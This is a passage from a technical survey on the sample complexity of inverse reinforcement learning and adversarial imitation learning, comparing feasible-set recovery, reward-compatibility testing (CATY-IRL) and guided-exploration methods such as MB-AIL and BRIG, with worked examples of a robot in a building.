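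Uniform policy evaluation offers another way around the condition, at least for values from the start state. Suppose that the learner knows the expert's actions, and that its model predicts the value of every policy to within ε₀ for rewards between −1 and 1. Let r̂ now be the reward that the formula gives with the learned model and no penalty. Inside the model, the U terms cancel exactly, so

V̂(π, r̂) = U(s₁, 1) − V̂(π, L),

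where V̂(π, L) treats L as if it were a reward. The true reward satisfies the same equation with V in place of V̂. L is at most H, so V̂(π, L) is off by at most Hε₀. And r̂ is at most 3H in size, so V̂(π, r̂) differs from the real value V(π, r̂) by at most 3Hε₀. Altogether, V(π, r) and V(π, r̂) differ by at most 4Hε₀. Running RF-Express with ε₀ = ε/(4H) is therefore enough, at a cost of about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. That is 640 million for the robot before constants, ten times the rate in Zhao and colleagues' theorem, but with no such restriction on ε.

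### The price remains when the learner can sample anywhere

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of about H³SA · min(S, A)/ε² episodes for environments with at least 130 states. When there are at least as many actions as states, this matches their upper bound except for a factor of H and logarithms. For a building with 2,000 rooms and four moves, the lower bound contains SA² where the upper bound contains S²A, which widens the gap by a factor of 500. Judging by these bounds alone, a better algorithm might avoid most of the extra factor of S in ordinary buildings.

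Metelli and colleagues rule that out under a closely related measure of error, even for a learner with a large advantage. Their learner can choose any state, action and step and see where the action leads, without having to reach that state first. It also knows the expert's policy. It still needs at least about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples in the worst case, provided there are at least nine states and 12 steps.

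The hard case resembles the one Jin and colleagues built for reward-free exploration, in which every action leads to many states with nearly equal probability. Here, each pattern of small differences between an action's transition probabilities and those of the expert's action gives a noticeably different feasible set. The learner therefore has to find out roughly S facts for each action, however it reached the state.

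Metelli and colleagues match this bound by sampling every combination equally often. After n samples of a combination, the error in its reward is about H√(S/n), so it takes H²S/ε² samples to reduce the error to ε. For the robot, that is 8,000 samples for each of 800 combinations, or 6.4 million in total.

That figure is far lower than 64 million episodes of ten steps each because the two guarantees differ. Metelli and colleagues require each reward to be accurate to within ε, and errors of that size can add up to Hε over an episode. Requiring accuracy of ε/H instead multiplies the number of samples by H², to 640 million, which is the number of steps in 64 million episodes. Going by these upper bounds, being able to sample anywhere does not improve the rate once there is a covering policy.

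The extra factor of S thus comes from the goal of recovering the whole set of rewards. Earlier analyses that Metelli and colleagues review are consistent with this. They measured the error for one reference reward instead of the worst reward in the set, and their bounds contain S where the new ones contain S².

### Why the set is out of reach in large environments

If known features determine the transitions, the number of samples needed for reward-free exploration no longer depends on the number of states, S. But Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm that recovers the feasible set needs a number of expert samples that grows in proportion to S, even when both the transitions and the rewards are linear in known features. This holds for a deterministic expert whom the learner can ask about any state.

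An example adapted from two of theirs shows why. A building has 2,000 rooms, and each episode starts in a random room and lasts one step. In each room, the expert can move toward a window or away from it. The only feature is 1 for moving toward the window and 0 for moving away, and the reward is that feature times an unknown weight θ between −1 and 1. If the expert moves toward the window in every room, the feasible set contains every θ from 0 to 1. If it moves away in just one room, only θ = 0 is left, because the expert's move would be suboptimal in that room under a positive weight and in all the others under a negative one. A learner can't tell these cases apart until it asks about the odd room, and it has to ask about 1,000 rooms to have an even chance of finding it.

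More exploration doesn't help, because the missing information is about the expert. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, including which states it visits, Lazzati and colleagues can recover the set with Wagenmaker and colleagues' reward-free algorithm in about H⁵d²/ε² episodes, where d is now the number of features. With five features, ten steps and ε = 0.5, that is about 10 million episodes, whether the building has 20 rooms or two million. A designer might know the full policy if the expert is a program with readable rules, but is unlikely to if the expert is a person.

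The example also suggests that part of the problem is how the set is defined. Under θ = 1, an expert that moves the wrong way in one room out of 2,000 loses only 0.0005 per episode on average. Yet the feasible set excludes θ = 1, just as it excludes θ = −1, under which the expert moves the wrong way in almost every room. Lazzati and colleagues therefore switched from asking whether a reward is in the set to measuring its non-compatibility.

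## How can any candidate reward be tested against the demonstrations?

The non-compatibility of a reward r is the best value that any policy can achieve under r, minus the expert's value under r:

C(r) = V(π*, r) − V(πᴱ, r).

Every reward in the feasible set scores 0 because the expert does as well as possible under it. Any other reward r gets a positive score, equal to the amount of reward the expert would give up if r were the true reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, the score can be as high as 2H.

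In the building with 2,000 rooms, a learner that measures scores no longer has to find the one room where the expert moves away from the window. A reward of 1 for moving toward a window scores 0.0005, and a reward of −1 for the same move scores 0.9995. About 400 demonstrations from random rooms are enough to estimate how often the expert moves toward a window to within about 0.05. That is accurate enough to tell the two rewards apart easily, even if the 400 demonstrations don't include the room where the expert moves away.

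### Muffin, cake or soup

Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with an expert who chooses once among a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. She slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the soup, so every demonstration shows her eating the muffin.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's true reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
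| Soup best, the others bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly ahead, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all of the last three rewards because the muffin isn't the best choice under any of them. But the score distinguishes the reward that puts the cake slightly ahead, which is nearly right, from the one that makes the muffin as bad as possible.

But the reward in the last row also scores 0.01, although it is wrong about both the cake and the soup. The expert never eats either one, so more demonstrations or a better score could not show how she ranks them.

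### What a low score does not guarantee

A robot that optimised the reward in the last row would serve soup, so a low score doesn't make a reward safe to optimise. Even a score of 0 doesn't, because other policies may be as good as the expert's under that reward and terrible under the true one.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, which extends the 2024 paper, prove that no algorithm can overcome this problem with demonstrations alone. Suppose some policy visits none of the states that the expert visits. Some feasible rewards give this policy a value of 0 and others a value of H, and the demonstrations fit both equally well. Whichever reward the learner picks, its estimate of the policy's value may be off by at least H/2, or 5 out of 10 for the robot. This holds even if the learner knows the transitions and the expert's policy perfectly.

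Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not contradict this result, because it compares an estimated reward with a true reward built from the same U and L, and the expert's U and L are unknown. The learner can confirm that a reward is safe to optimise by checking that every near-optimal policy under it has an occupancy close to the expert's. Apprenticeship learning aims directly for a close occupancy.

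The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the reward that makes soup best by 0.005 lowers its score from 2 to 0.01 without changing how it ranks the three foods. Any reward passes any positive threshold if it is scaled down enough, so scores are comparable only between rewards on the same scale. Dividing the expert's value by the best value would remove the dependence on scale, but this ratio changes when a constant is added to the reward. Lazzati and colleagues show that a measure unaffected by either rescaling or adding a constant could indicate only which of the two values is larger.

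### Testing a reward step by step

CATY-IRL, whose name is short for "compatibility for inverse reinforcement learning", estimates the score of any reward it receives:

1. It explores without a reward and learns a model of the transitions. In an environment small enough to list in full, it runs RF-Express. It does not look at the demonstrations during this step.
2. Given a candidate reward, it adds up the reward along each demonstration and averages the totals. This is its estimate of the expert's value.
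3. It plans the best policy for the candidate in the learned model and takes that policy's predicted value as its estimate of the best value.
4. It subtracts the expert's estimated value from the best one and accepts the candidate if the difference is at most a chosen threshold.

Only the exploration step involves the environment. The learner can repeat the others for as many candidates as it likes, with no new data.

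In the earlier robot example, the expert always walks past a certain door. Suppose a candidate reward gives 1 for each step spent in the laundry room. The expert never enters the laundry room, so its estimated value under this reward is 0. If the robot learned during exploration that it can reach the room through that door in three moves, the best policy spends the remaining seven steps there and earns 7. The learner rejects the candidate because the expert earns 7 less than the best policy. If the robot found no way in, the best value is also 0, and the learner accepts the candidate.

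Let V̂* and V̂ᴱ be the two estimates, and V* and Vᴱ the true values. By the triangle inequality, the error in the score is at most the sum of their errors:

|(V̂* − V̂ᴱ) − (V* − Vᴱ)| ≤ |V̂* − V*| + |V̂ᴱ − Vᴱ| ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The learner collects enough data for each of its two estimates to be within ε/2 of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both estimates are within ε/2 for all candidate rewards at once.

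The bound on the best value relies on uniform policy evaluation, which RF-Express provides. If every policy's predicted value is within ε/2 of its true value, the highest predicted value is within ε/2 of the highest true value. The test requires an estimate of how much reward the best policy collects, so a guarantee that planning finds a good policy would not be enough. *Reward Compatibility* includes an accurate estimate of the best value in its definition of reward-free exploration, but Jin and colleagues do not include it in theirs.

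A reward whose true score is within ε of the threshold can pass or fail the test. Suppose the best value under some candidate is 6 and the expert's is 5.6, so the true score is 0.4. With ε = 0.5, the robot might estimate these values as 6.2 and 5.4. The estimated score would then be 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the candidate. A threshold of ε keeps every feasible reward, and any reward that passes has a true score of at most 2ε. To accept only rewards with a true score of at most Δ, the designer can instead set the threshold to Δ − ε, but this may exclude some whose true score is between Δ − 2ε and Δ.

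### How much data the test needs

The table lists the proven bounds for CATY-IRL, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The examples use ten steps and ε = 0.5, and those with features use five features.

| Setting | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small environment, any reward | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² | 320,000 and 6.4 million |
| Small environment, rewards linear in d features | H³d/ε² | H³S²A/ε² | 20,000 and 6.4 million |
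| Linear environment | H³d/ε² | H⁵d²/ε² | 20,000 and 10 million |
| Small environment, one reward fixed in advance | H²/ε² | H³SA/ε² | 400 and 320,000 |

In the linear environment, neither amount depends on the number of states, even though the learner doesn't know the expert's policy. This is the main advantage over recovering the feasible set. In this environment, CATY-IRL explores with Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm instead of RF-Express. The table leaves out that algorithm's additional term in 1/ε. Neither of the two papers on CATY-IRL includes experiments.

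The first row requires 320,000 demonstrations, 80 times as many as behavioural cloning, but this figure is probably far too high. For a single reward fixed in advance, the total reward of each demonstration lies in a range proportional to H, so averaging about H²/ε² demonstrations is accurate enough. To cover every reward, the proof in *Reward Compatibility* considers the extreme ones, in which every entry is −1 or 1. There are 2^(HSA) of these, and the logarithm of that number adds a factor of HSA to the demonstrations required.

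Averaging the reward over demonstrations gives the same result as counting the expert's visits and multiplying by the reward. For a deterministic expert, the simpler analysis of counting therefore also applies to CATY-IRL, and 8,000 demonstrations are enough. Lazzati and colleagues suggest replacing the count with Xu and colleagues' method for deterministic experts, which would reduce the number to about 1,265 but require some extra interaction.

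### Testing only a few rewards

When the learner has only a constant number of rewards to test, the number of exploration episodes no longer includes the extra factor of S. CATY-IRL then runs BPI-UCBVI, a known-reward algorithm by Ménard and colleagues, once for each reward. BPI-UCBVI keeps an upper bound on the best achievable value and stops when this bound is close to the value of the policy it has found. The best value lies between the two, so the upper bound is an accurate estimate of it.

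For m rewards, this takes about m·log(m/δ)·H³SA/ε² episodes. Lazzati and colleagues prefer it to RF-Express when m·log(m/δ) is at most S + log(1/δ). This corrects the condition in the 2024 paper, which compared only log m with S and so left out the extra episodes needed to explore separately for each reward. With δ = 0.1 and constants left out, the new condition holds for up to five rewards in the robot's building and up to about 255 in a building with 2,000 rooms.

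A longer list doesn't necessarily bring back the factor of S. A learner that knows the list in advance could use reward-agnostic exploration, plan a policy for each reward and run each policy for about H²/ε² episodes to measure its value. If the robot has 100 rewards to test with ε = 0.01, this procedure takes about 2.5 billion episodes by Ridel and Cohen's bound for short lists, while RF-Express takes 16 billion. At ε = 0.5, the procedure would need more episodes than RF-Express, because finding the exploration policy takes too many episodes at low accuracy. The papers on CATY-IRL do not consider this option.

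### Why the demonstrations cannot reduce the worst case

CATY-IRL's exploration ignores the demonstrations, which seems wasteful. An expert's recordings might reveal which parts of the building matter, so that the robot could skip the rest. For testing every possible reward, however, Lazzati and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6.1 that this can't improve the worst-case rate. Any algorithm that estimates every score to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs at least about

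H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²

exploration episodes in some environment. CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithms, and the rate is the same as for reward-free exploration. The theorem allows the algorithm to study the demonstrations before and during exploration, and sets no limit on how many it has.

Suppose the expert steps into a closet at the start of every episode and stays there. Its demonstrations contain no information about the rest of the building. Under any candidate reward that is zero along the expert's path, the expert's value is 0, so the candidate's score is the best value available anywhere. To test all such candidates, the robot has to know the best value it could get elsewhere under each one, which it can't learn by visiting the closet.

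Most experts are more informative than this one, and the theorem does not rule out needing fewer episodes in those cases, because it guarantees only that each algorithm has some hard environment. In a given building, many moves may have predictable results, or the expert may pass through most of the rooms that are hard to learn about. An algorithm that adapts to these features could need far fewer than 6.4 million episodes.

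The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms with a narrower task. It requires an accurate score for every reward, but a learner that only accepts or rejects candidates doesn't need to distinguish a score of 6 from a score of 7 when the threshold is 0.5. It could reject a candidate as soon as it found a policy that clearly beats the expert under that reward. This would help with candidates far from the threshold, though perhaps not with the hardest ones.

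For a single reward, Theorem 6.1 gives a lower bound of H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε², which has no extra factor of S. The theorem does not determine the rate for lists that contain more than one reward but not all of them. *Reward Compatibility* nevertheless describes CATY-IRL's rate as unimprovable for every list too long to satisfy the paper's condition on m. That claim does not follow from the theorem, and the example with 100 rewards suggests that it is false when ε is small. Rewards that are linear in a few features are another open case, because CATY-IRL explores enough to cover every reward and no lower bound shows that this is necessary. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable in linear environments but have no lower bound for the test itself.

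### Experts who make mistakes

If the expert isn't optimal, even the true reward has a positive score. Lazzati and colleagues handle this by assuming that the expert's shortfall under the true reward lies in a known range. The new score is the distance between the expert's shortfall under the candidate reward and that range. If the range is 1 to 2, a candidate with a shortfall of 1.5 scores 0, one with a shortfall of 3 scores 1, and one with a shortfall of 0.4 scores 0.6.

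This requires no extra data in the general bounds, because an error in the shortfall changes its distance from a fixed range by at most the size of the error. Using a range that starts at 0 is the same as raising the threshold by the upper end of the range. A range that starts above 0 is more useful because, at a low enough threshold, it rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, under which the expert has no shortfall. That trivial explanation always remains possible when the expert is assumed to be optimal. In practice, though, a designer who doesn't know the true reward may have trouble saying how far the expert falls short under it.

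### When the learner cannot explore

Sometimes exploration is too dangerous, and the learner has only the demonstrations and a fixed set of other recorded episodes. If nobody in those recordings opens the door that the expert walks past, the learner can't tell whether it leads to the laundry, however many recordings it has. So the score of the laundry reward might be 0 or 7.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the single score with the lowest and highest scores that are consistent with the recorded transitions. Their algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, plans twice in the learned model. For actions that don't appear in the recordings, one plan assumes the most favourable next state for collecting reward and the other assumes the least favourable. Subtracting the expert's estimated value from each result gives the two scores. The learner can reject the reward if both scores are above the threshold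 and accept it if both are below. Otherwise the recordings aren't enough to decide, as with the laundry reward.

The number of recordings needed depends on p, the smallest positive probability with which the recorded policy visits any combination of state, action and step. The bound for handling every reward is about H⁴S/(ε²p), plus a smaller term for seeing every combination at least once. If the recordings covered all 80 pairs of room and move equally often at each step, p would be 1/80 and the robot would need 64 million episodes. If one combination turned up only once in 10,000 episodes, it would need 8 billion. Even with that many, the algorithm learns the range accurately but doesn't narrow it. Reward-free exploration avoids this problem because the robot can open the door itself.

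### One exploration stage for several tasks

One run of RF-Express lets a learner both plan for any reward and test any reward. Lazzati and colleagues generalise this into a problem they call objective-free exploration. The learner is given a class of tasks and explores an unknown environment without knowing which task it will face. Afterwards, it must be able to solve any task in the class to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

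They have proved this for a class that contains only planning and testing. Reward-free exploration is sufficient for both, and in small environments no other strategy has a better worst-case rate. They conjecture that it is also sufficient for imitating an expert from recordings that leave out its actions, and for a more general task they call matching performance.

Xu and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that apprenticeship learning also fits the definition. A robot could therefore explore once, then imitate one expert, test a designer's guesses about another expert's reward, and later plan for a reward that someone writes down. It would still need enough demonstrations from each expert.

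Other tasks may need a different kind of exploration. Suppose someone later wants to know how likely the robot is to fall down a shaft that it can reach at most once in a million episodes. RF-Express may never have visited the shaft, because its guarantee doesn't require learning about places the robot can hardly reach.

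## How do apprenticeship learners let the demonstrations guide exploration?

An apprenticeship learner only has to match one expert, so it may not need to prepare for every possible reward. Several methods skip the reward-free stage and use the demonstrations to decide what to explore in each new episode.

### Testing the best current plan

In their 2005 paper, Abbeel and Ng argued that a learner with a teacher does not need to explore deliberately at all. Their target was E³, an algorithm by Kearns and Singh that steers toward whatever its model predicts badly. On a helicopter, that includes maneuvers that end in a crash. Abbeel and Ng proposed this loop instead:

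1. Record the teacher and average the total reward of the recordings.
2. Fit a model of the transitions to all the data collected so far.
3. Plan the best policy in the model and run it on the real system.
4. Stop if it earns nearly as much as the teacher. Otherwise, add the new episodes to the data and go back to step 2.

The loop ends because every failure provides useful data. The recordings make the model accurate for the teacher's own policy, and data from later tests can't undo that. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it did choose must perform at least as well in the model. If that policy does clearly worse than the teacher's on the real system, the model's prediction for it was too high. By the Simulation Lemma, the policy must then sometimes reach state-action pairs where the model is wrong. For the robot, this happens in at least one episode in 320,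 and each visit improves the model. Only a limited number of these visits can occur before the model has no serious errors left.

The method is designed only to match the teacher's performance. If the model's estimate for a better policy is too low, the loop may stop without ever trying that policy. The advantage is that the learner tries only policies it expects to work. Abbeel and Ng report that they flew many dozens of such policies on their helicopter, and none deliberately jerked it back and forth as their human pilot had done before the crash.

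Even if the transitions are the same at every step, the guarantee requires about H⁵S³A/ε³ demonstrations, which is 26 billion for the robot. The bound on the number of rounds is about as large, and each round uses about H²/ε² episodes to test a policy, for a total of 10 trillion test episodes. The proof counts only one useful episode per round, so a more careful count would probably give a much smaller total.

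A more basic obstacle is that the loop needs a known reward to plan and to decide when to stop. An apprentice that doesn't know the reward has to replace it with something derived from the demonstrations.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, replace the known reward with a guess that changes after every episode. In each episode, their algorithm does the following:

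1. It runs the current policy once and adds the episode to its model of the transitions.
2. It estimates how much each action would earn under the current reward guess, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. It makes the actions with higher estimates somewhat more likely.
4. It shifts the reward guess toward whatever the expert does more often than the current policy, as in MB-TAIL's search for a matching policy.

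MB-TAIL has finished exploring when its search begins, but this learner is still collecting data, so the guess affects where it goes.

Suppose that the robot can go right, to a part of the building that it knows well and where the reward is 1 under the current guess. Going left has so far led to places where the guessed reward is zero. If the bonus for going left is 6/√n after n tries, the robot stops going left after about 36 tries, when the bonus falls below 1. A reward-free learner that has to reduce the same quantity to 0.25 needs 576 tries. The saving depends on the gap in guessed reward between the two sides, and it would disappear if the gap were only 0.25.

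The theorem's bonus is far larger than the one in this example. With the theorem's constants and 64 million episodes, the robot's bonus is about 490/√n, which falls below 1 only after about 240,000 tries.

### Why the two updates lead to a good policy

The proof treats the updates as two players in a game. Let r₁, …, r_K be the reward guesses over K episodes and π₁, …, π_K the policies. The policy player's regret, R_policy, is how much more the best single policy would have earned under these guesses than the learner's policies did. The reward player's regret, R_reward, is how much larger the total gap to the expert would have been under the worst single reward than under the guesses. If the learner knew the expert's occupancy exactly, then for every reward r,

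Σ [V(πᴱ, r) − V(πₖ, r)] ≤ Σ [V(πᴱ, rₖ) − V(πₖ, rₖ)] + R_reward ≤ R_policy + R_reward,

where the sums run over the K episodes. The first step follows from the definition of R_reward. The second holds because the expert's policy can't beat the best single policy. A method is called "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than K. When both players use such methods, the average gap to the expert shrinks toward zero under every reward, the true one included.

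The learner has only an estimate of the expert's occupancy, which adds an error that more interaction can't remove. With N demonstrations, Shani and colleagues bound the total gap over K episodes by about

√(H⁴S²AK) + K·√(H³SA/N).

Dividing by K gives the average gap, which is also the expected gap of a policy drawn at random from the K policies the learner tried. The first part falls to ε after H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or 64 million for the robot. The second part falls to ε with H³SA/ε² demonstrations, or 320,000 for the robot.

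Xu and colleagues convert this bound into a requirement of H²S/ε² demonstrations, which is 8,000 for the robot. For a deterministic expert, a simpler analysis based on visit counts gives the lower figure. The error in estimating the expert's behavior is a separate term in the proof, so a better bound on it can replace the original without changing the rest.

The regret bound also covers performance during learning, which reward-free exploration does not account for. If a robot does useful work while it learns, its early mistakes matter as well as its final policy.

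### Is exploration necessary with an expert?

Shani and colleagues respond to Abbeel and Ng that deliberate exploration adds little when the learner has about 1/ε³ demonstrations, because it can then model every state the expert is likely to visit. With fewer demonstrations, the model can be wrong even along the expert's own trajectories.

They tested this by running their algorithm with and without the bonus in a small environment, varying the number of demonstrations and using 400 random seeds for each. The total gap was consistently lower with the bonus, even when the demonstrations supplied the initial transition model. In a separate test, starting from a cloned policy also reduced the gap, although cloning alone was enough when there were plenty of demonstrations.

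A deep-learning version did well on simulated robot bodies with ten demonstrations per task, generally outperforming GAIL, Ho and Ermon's widely used method, which trains a network to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's. Guessing rewards that were linear in the state features worked almost as well as guessing them with a neural network. But Shani and colleagues describe no exploration bonus in this version, so its success is little help in judging whether the bonus matters on larger tasks.

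### The algorithm or the analysis?

On paper, the learner that uses the demonstrations to guide exploration does worse than MB-TAIL, which ignores them while exploring. For the robot, it needs 64 million interaction episodes and 8,000 demonstrations, while MB-TAIL needs 6.4 million and about 1,265. It would be odd if using the demonstrations made exploration take ten times as many episodes.

The difference in demonstrations comes from how each method estimates the expert's visits, not from exploration. Online apprenticeship learning counts the visits, while MB-TAIL uses the more accurate split estimate. Since the estimate enters the regret proof separately, the split estimate should also work in online apprenticeship learning, though the robot would need 8,000 extra episodes.

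The amount of interaction required differs by a factor of H. Shani and colleagues use a bonus of about H·√(S/n), which allows for the worst case at every step, as RF-UCRL does. RF-Express removes a factor of H by bounding the variance over a whole episode, and nothing in that argument requires the learner to ignore the demonstrations. The size of the algorithm's bonus comes from the analysis, so letting the demonstrations guide exploration probably doesn't require the extra H.

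Both methods have the factor S². In the regret proof, it appears once for each player. The reward player uses the model to predict where the current policy goes, and this prediction must be good even for the worst-case reward. The policy player works with reward guesses that depend on the data. For both players, Shani and colleagues bound the error by the total difference between the estimated and true transition probabilities, which brings in the extra S.

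The reward player could avoid this by using the rooms the robot visited in the latest episode instead of the model's prediction. One episode is a noisy sample, but the noise averages out over many episodes. The policy player has no equally simple remedy.

### Planning with the most favorable model

MB-AIL, the 2025 algorithm by Li, Zhou and Zhang, uses the latest episode to update its guess of the reward. It also replaces the bonus with a set of candidate transition models. After each episode, it keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then searches for the policy and model in this set that together give the highest predicted reward under the current guess, and runs that policy.

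Suppose the guess favors the laundry, and an untried door leads to the laundry in some of the remaining models and to a cupboard in others. The robot tries the door if, in the favorable models, going through it earns more reward than any route the robot already knows. If it finds the laundry, it has a good policy. If it finds the cupboard, the data count against the favorable models, which are ruled out after enough such episodes. The robot has no reason to open a door that leads to nothing rewarding in any remaining model.

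Li, Zhou and Zhang scale rewards so that a whole episode pays at most 1. Let σ² be the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any policy the planner might choose and any candidate reward, and σ_E² the largest variance under the expert's policy. Let |P| and |R| be the numbers of candidate transition models and rewards, or suitable counts of them if the classes are infinite. The main terms in the bounds are then

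- σ_E²·log|R|/ε² demonstrations, and
- σ²·D·log|P|/ε² interaction episodes.

D is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a wrong model can make a surprising prediction after agreeing with all the earlier data. Neither bound depends on H except through logarithms. Converting back to rewards of up to 1 per step brings in H², the same power that reward-free exploration needs when the transitions don't change from step to step. This supports the suspicion that the extra factor of H in the older bound comes from the analysis.

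As the variance falls to zero, the 1/ε² terms that involve it disappear, leaving terms in 1/ε and a small 1/ε² term from updating the reward guess. An environment in which each move has only one possible result is therefore much easier to learn than one with unpredictable results. Worst-case rates such as H³S²A/ε² don't reflect this difference.

The bounds suit large environments with few plausible models. They are poor for the robot's small building, where any transition probabilities are possible, because D is about SA, or 80, and log|P| is about S²A, or 1,600. The robot's ε is 0.05 on the new scale, and the variance of a total between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the main term is up to 13 million episodes. Reward-free exploration needs about 640,000 when the transitions are the same at every step. Even when σ² is zero, the additional term D·log|P|/ε is 2.6 million episodes, which is still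 more than reward-free exploration needs.

Li, Zhou and Zhang also find that cloning has the better rate when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. Cloning then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε, while their own bound is proportional to 1/ε². Cloning only has to copy actions, whereas a learner that matches the expert's total rewards has to average out the randomness in the demonstrations.

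### Experiments on simulated bodies

Li, Zhou and Zhang compared a neural-network version of MB-AIL with other methods on three MuJoCo tasks, in which a simulated body must move forward without falling. Each method received 64 demonstrations. One of the other methods was OPT-AIL, published in 2024 by Xu, Zhang and others, which estimates the values of actions directly instead of learning a transition model. The table shows total reward averaged over three seeds, and the approximate number of interaction steps OPT-AIL and MB-AIL needed to reach their best performance.

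| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | OPT-AIL steps | MB-AIL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

On Humanoid, the hardest of the three tasks, only MB-AIL comes near the expert. OPT-AIL never gets much beyond a third of the expert's score there, so its step count must refer to its own plateau. On the other two tasks, the final scores are close, but MB-AIL needs about a third as many steps.

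The experiments suggest that learning a model reduces the amount of interaction needed. They don't show whether guided exploration is better than a reward-free first stage, because none of the methods has such a stage.

In a further test on Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, but reducing the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer lowered the score from 4,170 to 705. This fits the claim that rewards are simpler to learn than policies, though a small policy network may also fail because it is hard to train.

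### Guided exploration in large environments

OPT-AIL has a theoretical guarantee for general classes of rewards and action values. Li, Zhou and Zhang report that, with rewards of up to 1 per step, the method needs about H²·log|R|/ε² demonstrations. The number of interaction episodes grows as H⁴/ε², multiplied by a measure of how hard the environment is to explore and by the logarithms of the sizes of the two classes.

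*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) studies environments that are linear in d known features. It drops the earlier assumption that every policy the learner tries provides data on every direction of the features, which had made exploration too easy. With one feature per state-action pair, a deterministic policy violates this assumption because it takes only one action in each state and provides no data on the others.

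BRIG, an algorithm for episodes of fixed length, needs about H²d/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² episodes. It improves on the scheme of two cautious players by letting one respond optimally to the other's latest move. The responding player has no regret to control, so only the other needs small, careful updates.

With five features, ten steps and ε = 0.5, BRIG needs about 2,000 demonstrations and 5 million episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues' method for reward-free exploration needs about 10 million episodes in the same setting, even without the additional term in its bound. Judging by these bounds, guided exploration needs fewer episodes whenever there are fewer features than steps. With one feature per state-action pair, BRIG's bound rises to about 20 billion episodes for the robot's building, which makes it useless.

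Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study demonstrations that record only the features of what the expert encounters, not its actions. For example, a learner might have a video of an expert robot's route but no log of its commands. Cloning is impossible because there are no actions to copy. The same two-player scheme still works, since the reward player only needs to compare features. Episodes have no fixed end, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The method needs an amount of interaction proportional to d³/((1 − γ)^4.5·ε²), whereas Viano and colleagues' algorithm for endless episodes needs d³/((1 − γ)⁸·ε⁴).

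### Starting from a cloned policy

Cloning the expert from demonstrations before exploring helps surprisingly little in practice, because the cloned policy usually gets worse as soon as the interactive phase begins. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the reward estimate, which still starts out random, so the first updates train a good policy to collect a meaningless reward.

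Their remedy, CoPT-AIL, gets the first reward guess from the clone too. They assume that the expert randomises, choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Taking logarithms then gives

log πᴱ(a | s, h) = r(s, a, h) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, h)·V(s′, h + 1) − V(s, h),

where V is the expert's value from each state onward, adjusted for the randomness of its choices. The two V terms cancel along an episode, just as the U terms do in the formula for the feasible reward set. They change every policy's value by the same amount, so the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. One run of cloning therefore supplies both a starting policy and a starting reward.

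The paper's explanation for why cloning the policy alone fails is less convincing than its remedy. It attributes the failure to a term in its bound on the imitation gap after K rounds. This term compares how far the first policy falls short of the expert under the true reward and under the first guess of the reward. But a cloned policy is close to the expert under any reward chosen independently of the demonstrations. With 1,265 demonstrations, the robot's cloned policy falls short by at most about 1.6, so the term is at most about 3.2/K. The term for improving the policy is about 25/√K, which is larger for every K. These figures omit constants and logarithms, but they suggest that the bound does not explain the early decline.

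CoPT-AIL outperformed existing methods in Xu, Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their analysis of cloning the policy alone assumes that the learner can compute the exact value of its current policy in each round. It therefore bounds the number of rounds but doesn't count the episodes the learner needs to learn how the environment works.

### How much interaction is unavoidable?

All the bounds on interaction so far are upper bounds. Lower bounds for imitation are scarce, partly because cloning needs no interaction if there are enough demonstrations. A lower bound on interaction must therefore assume that the learner has a limited number of demonstrations or sees only part of what they show.

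In Moulin, Neu and Viano's setting, the learner doesn't see the expert's actions. According to Li, Zhou and Zhang, they prove that a learner in a linear environment needs at least about d/((1 − γ)²·ε²) interactions. If we replace 1/(1 − γ) with H and give each state-action pair its own feature, so that d = SA, the bound becomes H²SA/ε², or 32,000 interactions for the robot. It is proportional to S, not S².

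Li, Zhou and Zhang's own lower bound allows the learner to see actions and shrinks as the demonstrations accumulate. In their hard environment, the first action sets many switches at once, and the unknown right positions affect whether the agent reaches a rewarding state or a dead end. With N demonstrations, any learner needs at least about

σ²·(log|P|)²·e^(−N)/ε²

episodes. They conclude that MB-AIL's use of interaction is the best possible, up to logarithms, when N is much smaller than (log|P|)².

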